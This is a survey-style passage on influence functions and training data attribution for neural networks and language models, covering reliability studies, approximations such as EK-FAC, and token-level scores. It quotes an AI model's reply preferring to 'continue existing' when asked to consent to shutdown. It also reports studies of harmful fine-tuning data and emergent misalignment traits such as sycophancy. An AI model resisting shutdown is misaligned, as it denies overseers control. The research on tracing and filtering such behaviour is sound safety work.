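Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, measured how much these violations matter. They first used flower measurements to train a network with one hidden layer of five neurons, small enough for them to invert the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the layer from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too.

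On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters but only 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much larger image classifier. Weight decay did not reliably help, since some networks trained on small colour photographs did better without it.

For ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining measurements were themselves unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one of their two test images changed by 0.68, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single photograph.

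Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

| Part of the gap | Cause |
|---|---|
| Warm start | Retraining begins from scratch, but the estimate begins from the trained parameters |
| Proximity | Damping penalises moving away from the trained parameters |
| Non-convergence | Retraining also continues unfinished training |
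| Linearisation | The formula extrapolates from a tiny change in an example's weight |
| Solver | The recursion only approximates the inverse-Hessian product |

The top three parts accounted for most of the gap in every network they tried, including a small language model. Bae and colleagues argue that these are differences between two questions rather than errors, and they define the quantity that influence functions do approximate. They call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). With the sign convention used so far, it is

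$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}}(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i),\, f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) + \epsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

Here $\theta^s$ denotes the trained parameters, whether or not training has converged, and $f$ denotes the model's logits. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ measures how far the output on training example $i$ has moved from the trained model's output. Setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ corresponds to removing $z$. The PBRF therefore describes how the trained model would change if it unlearned one example while its other predictions and its parameters were kept close to their current values.

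The divergence replaces the training loss so that the trained model counts as optimal. Suppose the model gives a favourable review a 0.8 probability of being positive. Raising this to 0.9 would lower the ordinary loss from 0.22 to 0.11, so further training would keep raising the probability. The divergence is zero at 0.8 and rises to 0.04 at 0.9, so only the changed weight of $z$ can cause the model to change.

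*Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that, with damping and the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the influence formula gives the exact rate of change of the PBRF at $\epsilon = 0$. The table shows how well influence estimates ranked the effects of removing random training examples, 20 per network, from a set of handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from the trained model | PBRF |
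|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Influence estimates match the PBRF well partly because Bae and colleagues defined it to include the approximations that influence functions already make. The match does show that the remaining errors are fairly small. Someone debugging an existing classifier may also find it more useful to predict the effect of a small change to that classifier than the result of retraining. But influence scores have near-zero correlations with the effects of retraining, so a high score is poor evidence that the model would have behaved differently if it had been trained without the example.

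Schioppa and colleagues tested the same limit on text. They took a BERT sentiment classifier, slightly reduced the weight of one training example, and continued training with the same batches in the same order as an unchanged run. After a few steps, influence scores predicted the differences in test loss between the two runs well, but the correlation then fell quickly and stayed near zero. A small difference in the parameters grows at every later step, until an estimate based on small changes no longer applies.

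This also affects TracIn. Schioppa and colleagues show that its sum over training steps leaves out a term, because changing one step changes the gradients at all later steps.

### Comparisons on text

Researchers who use influence functions on text often remove a group of training examples, because a group's combined effect is easier to measure than a single example's. In their 2021 comparison of attribution methods, Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed the 50 or 500 top-ranked training examples for each of 50 test inputs and retrained BERT. The table shows the average change in the probability of the label the model originally predicted.

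| Method | Sentiment, 50 removed | Sentiment, 500 removed | Inference, 50 removed | Inference, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| Influence function | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| RelatIF | −0.071 | −0.537 | −0.068 | −0.347 |
| Gradient dot product | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |
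| Euclidean similarity | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |

Removing 500 examples had a large effect with every method. With 50, most of the changes were close to those from random removal, so the scores give little information about small sets of examples, such as the lists of five influential reviews that Meng and colleagues print.

Euclidean similarity did about as well as the influence function on sentiment, although it uses no gradients. This may be partly because examples near a test input in a trained classifier's internal representation mostly share its predicted label, so removing 500 of them weakens that label in that region. The test had no control that removed random examples with the predicted label, which would show how much the rankings add. The gradient methods also used only BERT's last layer here, a choice that later work disputes.

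Li, Zhao and colleagues judged influence functions more harshly after testing them on larger models (*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In one test, they mixed 20 harmful instruction-answer pairs with varying numbers of harmless ones. Llama 2 complied with 0.5% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and with 90% after fine-tuning on the mixed data. The harmful examples as a group therefore caused the increase, so a good attribution method should rank them above the harmless ones.

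The table shows how often each method did so. The influence column gives results for the best of three gradient-based methods, and the other column gives results for ranking examples by the similarity of the model's internal representations.

| Share of harmful examples | Llama 2, influence | Llama 2, similarity | Mistral, influence | Mistral, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 100% |
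| 25% | 52.5% | 97.5% | 35.0% | 98.3% |
| 8% | 7.3% | 97.7% | 21.2% | 96.0% |

The influence scores for Llama 2 achieved 8%, no better than picking an example at random. This is strong evidence of failure because the fine-tuning runs established the right answer. In another test, Li and colleagues assumed that the most influential examples for an input must belong to the same class as the input, such as the same emotion. That assumption favours similarity, but models fine-tuned on examples chosen by similarity also did better on two of the three datasets.

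One of the three causes they name is error in the inverse-Hessian product. They prove that when the Hessian has low rank, damping makes its inverse resemble a multiple of the identity matrix, so the influence score reduces to a gradient dot product. Their scores with and without the Hessian were indeed often almost identical. But the approximation holds only in directions where the curvature is small compared with the damping constant, and the few high-curvature directions may matter most.

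Another cause is uncertain convergence. Influence scores rose and fell in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next, while the similarity scores stayed reliable.

Their most fundamental objection is that changes in parameters don't correspond to changes in behaviour. Harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but had very different effects on safety. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the influence formula multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the test loss, so the result depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, as we would expect if each had moved 0.13 in directions at right angles to each other.

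### Removing a property from the training data

The most careful test so far first establishes which training sentences taught a model something. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property, such as the correct use of reflexives, and trained one language model on the full training text and another on only the sentences without that property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked whether influence scores pointed to the sentences withheld from the second model.

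The experiments used GPT-2-type models, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens, and covered four grammatical constructions as well as facts about the world. The split worked well for some properties. For negative polarity items, words like "anymore" that normally need a negation, the largest model's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But for quantifiers after "there", accuracy stayed above chance, perhaps because the filter had missed some sentences.

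Each grammatical test item pairs an acceptable sentence $s^+$ with an unacceptable one $s^-$ that differs only in the property. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked five million training sentences by the difference in influence:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-)$$

The subtraction removes effects common to both sentences. For example, a training sentence about boys might affect "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" equally, so its difference would be near zero. The table shows the share of the top ten sentences that contained the property, for whichever influence method had the largest share.

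| Property | Example | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% |
| Negative polarity items | "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% |
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on mixed public text | "Paris is in France" | 35% |
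| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | "Paris is in France" | 26% |

Even the lowest share is far above chance. For a fact with 100 supporting sentences among five million, ten sentences chosen at random would include one of them about once in 5,000 draws. On average, sentences with the property also had a larger $\Delta I$ than the rest in most combinations of construction, model size and influence method. The exceptions involved reflexives and negative polarity items.

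For those two constructions, ranking by the difference worked much better than ranking by the acceptable sentence alone. In ordinary use nobody has the matching unacceptable sentence, so the results in the table are somewhat optimistic. The results also support the idea behind hybrid methods, because influence on a narrowly defined quantity was more informative than influence on the loss of a whole sentence.

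Most of the retrieved grammatical sentences without the property were still relevant. Some contained part of the pattern, such as a negation without a polarity item, and others contained related words. About 30% of the retrieved sentences with a polarity item had a different one from the test sentence, so the influence scores did not depend only on matching words.

The results for facts are harder to interpret. In the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," made up 22%, overlapping with the other groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to their scaling of gradients to unit length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

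Removing the supporting sentences also did surprisingly little damage to factual knowledge. The Wikipedia model knew roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts with enough support in its training text. The model trained without the relevant sentences lost 261 of these but still knew roughly 400, and it gained about 160 facts that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that the gains arise because removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, eliminates a competing answer to a question about Prague. They trained each model only once, so some of the gains and losses may also be chance differences between the two training runs. The 261 test facts may therefore include some lost for reasons unrelated to the missing sentences.

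The choice of Hessian mattered here. K-FAC, which approximates each layer's part of the Hessian as a product of two smaller matrices, did best on all four constructions, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity without a Hessian was consistently the weakest. In the earlier comparisons the Hessian hardly mattered, but those used fine-tuned models and adjusted only some of the parameters.

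The experiment shows that the removed sentences mattered as a group. It doesn't measure the effect of removing the ten sentences that a method ranked highest, and it relies on linguistic judgement to decide that a sentence without the property is relevant. The retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* supports that judgement for grammar, but the factual results have no equivalent check.

### Twelve methods compared with one another

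If several methods selected the same training examples, it would be somewhat reassuring, even without retraining. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven language models and five fine-tuning tasks. The methods use four sources of information: gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, and shared words.

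Methods with different sources agreed little, and this pattern changed little from model to model. Gradient-based and embedding-based rankings were almost uncorrelated. Schoenegger and Roth also trained a simple classifier to predict, from one method's scores, which of two documents another method would rank higher. Its accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only when the two methods had the same source, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

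Some gradient methods with and without the Hessian had a negligible rank correlation but predicted each other's pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking. Another explanation is possible because they fitted the classifier separately for each test input, which let it learn to reverse the other method's order. Its accuracy is then roughly $(1 + |\tau|)/2$, where $\tau$ is the share of document pairs that both methods order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero would mean that the two rankings agree for some test inputs and are nearly reversed for others, so the methods would not be interchangeable.

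### Saliency scores for randomised models

The standard check for saliency scores is to erase what the model has learned and see whether the scores change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. Plain gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced almost the same map throughout.

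In a companion test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised them. Plain gradients again changed substantially, as they should, because the labels were no longer related to the images.

A hybrid method depends on passing these tests. If a saliency score does not change with the parameters, $\nabla_\theta s_t$ is zero, and so is every training example's influence on the score. Guided backpropagation would therefore be a poor choice for tracing a word back to the training data. The plain gradient that Meng and colleagues chose meets this minimum requirement.

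After several layers of an image model were randomized, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, although the signed ranking of its pixels barely resembled the original. The method multiplies the gradient by the input, so part of the image appears in the map regardless of the model.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with a BERT sentiment classifier in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. Once the weights were random, the integrated gradients scores no longer resembled the originals, with or without the multiplication. They explain that summing over the embedding dimensions cancels much of the input's contribution. This makes the test easier to pass on text, since a sum of many positive and negative entries can change completely after almost any disturbance.

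Pezeshkpour and colleagues applied the same idea to training data attribution by comparing each method's ranking of training examples in a trained BERT model with its ranking in an untrained one. Most correlations were close to zero, but on sentiment the correlation was −0.30 for influence functions, compared with −0.02 for RelatIF. Part of the influence-function ranking evidently comes from something other than what the model learned.

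*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that passing such a test is only a minimum requirement, because a method can respond to the model and still be useless for a particular task. The result also depends on the data. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a version of the test in which each image contained several objects but only one determined the label.

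A stricter check compares saliency with the effect of changing the input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the weakness of gradients in this check as a mismatch between local sensitivity and the size of the changes people make. For example, replacing "best" with another word is a large step in embedding space, and the gradient describes only the first small part of it.

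In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared SHAP, which divides a prediction among features, with gradient-based scores, using GPT-2 Small and film-review sentences. They scored the model's internal features instead of words. When they inserted a word that carried sentiment, attribution ranked an affected feature above an unaffected one 79% of the time. When they deleted such a word, it did so 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. If the same holds for words, saliency scores are more reliable for explaining the effect of a word that is present, such as "best", than for detecting that a word such as "not" is missing.

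### How the errors combine

Computing influence on a saliency score requires a mixed second derivative, and each derivative magnifies small irregularities in the model. Suppose the label's score contains a ripple $0.01 \sin(100(x + \theta))$, where $x$ is an embedding entry and $\theta$ is a parameter. The ripple changes the score by at most 0.01, but it changes the saliency by up to 1 and the derivative of the saliency with respect to $\theta$ by up to 100. A model can therefore have stable predictions and usable saliency scores even when its influence-on-saliency scores are mostly noise.

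Networks with ReLU neurons, which output zero below a threshold, have the opposite problem. For a single neuron $a\max(0, wx + b)$, the saliency of $x$ is $aw$ when $wx + b$ is positive. This doesn't depend on $b$, so the influence formula gives zero effect for changes in $b$. But lowering $b$ enough makes $wx + b$ negative, which reduces the saliency to zero.

The inverse-Hessian product then adds the errors of ordinary influence functions. Leaving out the Hessian avoids this computation but makes the scores depend on which weights the network uses to represent its function. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) extends this concern from saliency to training data attribution. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every prediction and every token's saliency unchanged. In a gradient dot product, however, the incoming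 weights now contribute a hundredth as much and the outgoing weights a hundred times as much. An exact inverse Hessian, where one exists, would cancel this change.

Among other hybrid methods, TFA with influence functions also needs a mixed second derivative, here for the training text. TracIn-WE needs only first derivatives, so it avoids the magnified ripple, but it still sums over training steps in the way that Schioppa and colleagues criticise.

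These errors matter less if people treat the explanation as a hypothesis. A person who sees "best" paired with a review containing "the best way to" can edit the training data and observe the result. The explanation then only has to be right often enough to shorten the search. The students in the user study similarly tested suspicious words by querying the model.

Such a check doesn't always require full retraining. For sentences that BERT had misclassified, Schioppa and colleagues took the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction, changed their labels to the correct one, and fine-tuned the model for at most 50 steps. This corrected clearly more errors than relabelling random examples that originally had the same wrong label. One could check a hybrid explanation similarly, by replacing the marked word in the influential reviews, fine-tuning briefly, and comparing the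 result with the effect of making the same edit in other reviews.

### Testing influence on saliency directly

An extension of the removal test proposed earlier for "best" could directly test Meng and colleagues' formula. One would remove the training examples that rank highest for a token's saliency, retrain the model, and measure that saliency again instead of the label's probability or the model's accuracy.

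For a set of removed examples $G$, the formula predicts a change of

$$\Delta s_t \approx -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z \in G} I(z, s_t)$$

The test would compare this prediction with the measured change in logit-based saliency across many test inputs and groups of training examples with high, medium and low influence. Useful controls would be random examples with the same label, examples chosen by BM25, and examples with the highest ordinary influence on the prediction. If the last group changed the token's saliency just as much, the extra derivative would have added nothing.

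Running the test in two ways would also help. Retraining from scratch tests whether the examples were necessary for the model to become sensitive to the word. Training the existing model for a few more steps, with the batches in a fixed order, is closer to what the formula estimates. A method that failed the first test but passed the second could still guide repairs to an existing model.

Neither version would show that the token mattered for the prediction. Showing this needs a separate check, such as masking the token and seeing whether the label changes.

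Random variation between training runs determines how much computation the test takes. If a token's saliency varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between the averages of two sets of $m$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. Detecting a change of $\sigma$ at two standard errors therefore takes eight runs with the examples and eight without them, and detecting a change half as large takes 32 of each.

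## Measurements on large language models

Researchers can afford to train a BERT classifier 64 times, but even one extra training run can cost too much for a language model with billions of parameters. For large models, they therefore rely mostly on influence estimates and fine-tuning experiments.

It is also less clear what to explain when a model writes an answer instead of predicting a single label. The model produces one token at a time, each with its own probability, so researchers must choose whether to explain a single token, the whole answer, or a trait that many answers share. A 50-token answer to a 100-token prompt has 5,000 saliency scores for the prompt alone, and Meng and colleagues' method would need a separate inverse-Hessian product for each score.

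Perhaps partly for this reason, none of the methods below computes input saliency. They resemble hybrid methods only in structure. Several divide a training example's influence among its tokens, as TFA aims to do. One method, Concept Influence, replaces the test loss in the influence formula with another quantity, as Meng and colleagues did.

### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

A language model learns to predict every token of a training text from the tokens before it, so the loss is a sum with one term per token:

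$$L(z, \theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) split each test text into a prompt and a completion, and estimated how training texts affect the log-probability of the completion. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, compared with 300 million for the largest model in earlier work with influence functions, which was an image model.

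The full Hessian of the 52-billion-parameter model would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. The recursion that Koh and Liang used avoids storing it, but can take thousands of steps for every query. Grosse and colleagues instead use EK-FAC, a corrected version of the K-FAC approximation. They fit EK-FAC once and reuse it for all queries.

K-FAC treats each layer separately and takes advantage of the form of a layer's gradient. If a layer receives the activations $a$ and the gradient with respect to its output is $g$, the gradient for its weights at one token is the product $g a^\top$. The layer's Gauss-Newton Hessian is an average over such products, and K-FAC replaces this average with a product of two averages:

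$$G_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top \otimes gg^\top\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[aa^\top\right] \otimes \mathbb{E}\left[gg^\top\right]$$

$\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $G_\ell$ has a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have a million each. Inverting the two smaller matrices is enough to invert their Kronecker product.

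The K-FAC approximation is exact if activations and gradients are independent, and can be far off if they aren't. Suppose a layer has a single weight. For half of the tokens, $a^2$ is 4 and $g^2$ is 0, and for the other half, $a^2$ is 0 and $g^2$ is 4. The true curvature is the average of $a^2 g^2$, which is 0, but K-FAC estimates $2 \times 2 = 4$. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's principal directions but measures the curvature along each one directly, so here it would give 0.

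EK-FAC predicted the PBRF, the small local change that influence functions approximate, about as well as the slower recursion did. Grosse and colleagues did not test how well the PBRF reflects training. They also analysed only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and not the attention layers.

The other slow step is computing a gradient for every candidate training text. To compute fewer gradients, the researchers either reused each one for dozens of queries or first filtered the texts by word overlap with the query. They could still search only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some of the most influential texts.

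### What larger models respond to

In one query, an AI assistant is asked to consent to being shut down and replies that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training texts all shared short strings of tokens with the query but had little to do with its meaning. One was a news report about a government that "has no right to continue existing".

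For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text was a scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, regrets that the crew can't stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert. These texts shared few tokens with the query. Grosse and colleagues found the same shift towards abstract similarity in queries about programming, mathematics and other languages, so the objection that influential examples merely share words with the test input seems to weaken as models grow. (The assistant's reply came from a fine-tuned model, but they computed influence on the pretrained one.)

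Word order also mattered. A training text had a substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. When the order was reversed, the influence fell to nearly zero. A search that counts shared words would rank both versions equally, so this result is further evidence that the scores depend on more than vocabulary.

### What a token's share means

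The gradient of a layer's weights is a sum over the positions in the training text, so influence can be split the same way. Yu and colleagues write out this split in their study of design choices. With $f$ for the log-probability of the completion, and with damping $\lambda$, the share of position $t$ is

$$I_t(z, f) = -\sum_\ell \nabla_{\theta_\ell} f^\top \left(G_\ell + \lambda I\right)^{-1} \mathrm{vec}\left(g_{\ell,t}\, a_{\ell,t}^\top\right)$$

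where $\mathrm{vec}$ turns the matrix into a single list of numbers. The shares add up to the influence of the whole text on the layers included, and a positive share supports the completion. Unlike TFA, the split requires no derivative with respect to the training text's embeddings.

Yu and colleagues, citing Grosse and colleagues, point out that a token's share is not the effect of deleting that token. The activations $a_{\ell,t}$ contain information from earlier tokens, and the gradient $g_{\ell,t}$ also depends on later tokens, because the model's output at one position affects its predictions at later positions.

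In the training sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", for example, the model predicts "Warsaw" at the position of "in", using information about Curie that attention has carried there. Much of the influence on a question about Curie's birthplace could therefore fall on "in", and "Curie" could get a small share even though the sentence would be useless without it. A heatmap of shares can show which phrase or sentence a weight update comes from, but it is unreliable for single words.

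### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. An EK-FAC share measures a training token's effect on the entire completion, so it can't show which output word the token affected. The completion could in principle be split too, but they argue that a simple implementation would use far too much memory.

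Their alternative is to watch how losses vary together as the parameters move. They continue training from the finished model with random noise added to each step, and a penalty of strength $\gamma$ keeps the parameters close to their starting point. At each step they record the loss on every token of the training and test texts. The influence of training token $s$ on test token $s'$ is then

$$\mathrm{BIF}(s, s') = -\mathrm{Cov}\left(\ell_s(\theta), \ell_{s'}(\theta)\right)$$

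Suppose a model has one parameter. Near its trained value, let the two losses have slopes $a$ and $b$, and let the total training loss have curvature $h$. The noise then moves the parameter with variance $1/(h + \gamma)$, so the score is $-ab/(h + \gamma)$, which is the ordinary influence on the test loss with damping constant $\gamma$. For larger movements, the covariance also reflects curvature that the ordinary influence formula leaves out.

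The token score has a clearer meaning than an EK-FAC share. It estimates the effect of giving the loss on one token slightly more weight in training, with the rest of the text unchanged. In Pythia-2.8B, the strongest links included those between "She" and the French "elle", "3" and "three", and "objectives" and "goals".

These pairs look sensible, but the method's results in a numerical test on language were disappointing. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a model with only 14 million parameters on 100 random halves of a dataset, then correlated the predicted losses with the actual ones. The average correlation was 0.110 for their method, the best result from a wide search over settings, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for plain gradient similarity. The method matched EK-FAC on small photographs, so the problem may, as they suspect, lie in sampling parameters for language models.

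The Bayesian method's speed relative to EK-FAC depends on the task. For 400 training texts and 18 queries on Pythia-2.8B, it was about a hundred times faster, largely because EK-FAC needs a long fitting stage. However, EK-FAC needs that fitting only once, even for many queries, while the Bayesian method must evaluate every text at every noisy step.

### Training on the output instead

Influence can also run in the opposite direction. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) take a text that the model has generated and make two altered copies of the model. Ten training steps make the text more likely in one copy, $\theta_-$, and ten steps make it less likely in the other, $\theta_+$. A training example's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies, and a token's score is

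$$\sigma_t = \left|\log p_{\theta_+}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_-}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right|$$

Reversing the direction works because the influence formula is symmetric. If a small step on text A lowers the loss on text B, an equally scaled step on B lowers the loss on A by the same amount. To first order, the method is therefore an influence function that omits the sign and keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian.

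Because the token scores drop the sign, the heatmap doesn't show whether a highlighted token became more or less likely. The token scores also don't sum to the example's score. If one token's log-probability differs by +2 between the copies and another's by −2, each token scores 2, but together they contribute nothing to the example's score.

The experiments used GPT-2-type models trained on Wikipedia abstracts or on books from Project Gutenberg. Given the prompt "Ancient Rome.", the Wikipedia model generated text about a civilization "centered on the city of Rome". The top-ranked training text contained that exact phrase, and the phrase's tokens were among those with the highest scores.

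To check the rankings, Berdoz and colleagues removed the top 20, 50 or 100 training passages for a handful of texts generated by the book model and retrained it from scratch. The loss on those texts rose more than when they removed passages chosen by BM25, TrackStar or a text-embedding model. This supports the ranking of whole passages, although the sample is tiny. They state that they have not established a causal role for the highlighted tokens.

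The three token scores therefore measure different things:

| Method | What a training token's score measures | Signed? | Do token scores add up to the example's score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC shares | The part of the weight update made at the token's position | Yes | Yes |
| Bayesian influence functions | How the token's loss varies with the loss on an output token | Yes | Yes, unless converted to correlations |
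| Bidirectional method | How far the token's log-probability differs between the two altered models | No | No |

### How relevant tokens get lost

Token scores can also improve the ranking of whole documents. Yu and colleagues showed this with the invented functions they taught Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and with invented rules for sending objects to a particular queue. For each function or rule with $N$ supporting documents, they measured recall, the share of those documents that a method ranked in its top $N$.

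Redundancy reduced recall sharply. As the number of documents per function rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The distractors that made TRAK fail also lowered EK-FAC's recall.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how token scores are combined into a document's score. Only a few tokens state the fact, and the rest add noise. Suppose one token in a 100-token document has a score of 10, and the others have independent random scores with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the other 99 scores then has a standard deviation of about 10, so the noise is as large as the signal. Yu and colleagues avoided much of this noise by averaging only the highest token scores, usually the top ten.

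The loss function makes the problem worse. If the model gives a training token the probability $p$, the gradient of the ordinary loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\left(-\log p\right) = (1 - p)\, \nabla_\theta\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

A model that has learned a fact well may assign a probability of 0.99 to the token that states it, and the factor $1 - p$ then shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth. Repetition probably increases this shrinkage, since a model that has read 50 documents about a function will be more confident. Using negative log-odds as the loss removes the factor. Computing saliency scores from probabilities introduces a similar factor, $p(1-p)$, which distorts influence on those scores.

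The table shows the recall of the gradient dot product for 50 functions, with 50 documents each and an equal number of distractors. Choosing documents at random would give a recall of 0.01.

| Tokens in the average | Ordinary loss | Negative log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Top 10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Changing the loss also changed which words were highlighted. In a document about one of the queue rules, the names of items scored highest under the ordinary loss, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Under negative log-odds, the words for the outcome scored highest, and the document rose to 12th. A token heatmap therefore depends on the choice of loss, which its reader may not know.

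In the removal experiment on real facts, the new loss helped other methods besides TRAK. With both changes, the drop in accuracy at the largest number of removals grew from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the gradient dot product. Selecting the top tokens mattered little here, changing the drop by at most six points in either direction. Yu and colleagues chose the number of tokens using known answers, which would not be available in practice, and they tested only single-token answers.

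### Influence on an internal direction

The methods so far explain particular outputs. Kowal and colleagues want to explain traits such as sycophancy, which no single answer captures. Their method, Concept Influence, starts from a direction $v$ in the model's internal activations. The dot product of $v$ with the activations $a_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$ measures how strongly the model represents a concept when it processes the text $x$:

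$$f_v(x) = v^\top a_\ell(x)$$

This activation takes the place that the saliency score $s_t$ has in Meng and colleagues' formula:

| Meng and colleagues | Kowal and colleagues |
|---|---|
| $I(z, s_t) = -\nabla_\theta s_t^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$ | $I(z, f_v) = -\nabla_\theta f_v^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$ |
| Which training examples make the prediction sensitive to this word? | Which training examples make the model represent this concept more strongly? |

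(Kowal and colleagues print their formula without the minus sign, which would give negative scores to the examples that strengthen the concept.)

Concept Influence is easier to compute reliably, because the gradient of $f_v$ takes one backward pass and needs no mixed second derivatives. But it does not identify any word in the test or training text, and someone must choose the concept first, whereas the salient token comes from the model.

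Kowal and colleagues derive two faster scores by simplifying the formula. Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix and applying the chain rule leaves

$$-v^\top J_{\text{test}}\, J_{\text{train}}^\top\, \nabla_a L(z)$$

where each $J$ is the table of derivatives of the layer's activations with respect to the parameters. They then replace the product of the two tables with the identity matrix too. What remains, $-v^\top \nabla_a L(z)$, measures whether fitting the training example would push the activations along $v$.

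The projection difference approximates this push by comparing the activations on the training answer $y$ with those on the answer $y'$ the model would have written. The vector filter leaves out $y'$. The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 training examples.

| Method | Score | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Influence on the loss for test answers | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Influence on $f_v$ | 1,170 |
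| Projection difference | $v^\top\left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right]$ | 142 |
| Vector filter | $v^\top a(x, y)$ | 57 |

The times for the two slower methods don't include fitting the Hessian. At these rates, Concept Influence would take almost two weeks to process a million examples, while the vector filter would take only 16 hours.

The fast methods remove the test input from the formula along with the tables, so they give each training example the same score for every prompt. They can rank data by its likely effect on a trait but can't explain a particular answer. The derivation is also loose, since the product of the tables isn't guaranteed to resemble the identity matrix, so experiments are needed to determine whether the fast scores work.

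### Filtering out misaligned examples

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. They used two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, and four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics with wrong solutions. Half of the examples in each dataset were bad and half were harmless.

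They fine-tuned each model on the mixed data, ranked the training examples by their influence on "evil" or sycophancy, removed part of the data and fine-tuned again. Another language model then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the new model's answers showed the trait.

Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting where it had appeared. Training on only the top 10–20% often made the model more evil than training on everything. With the insecure code, Qwen had an evil score of about 1 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times that after training on only the selected examples.

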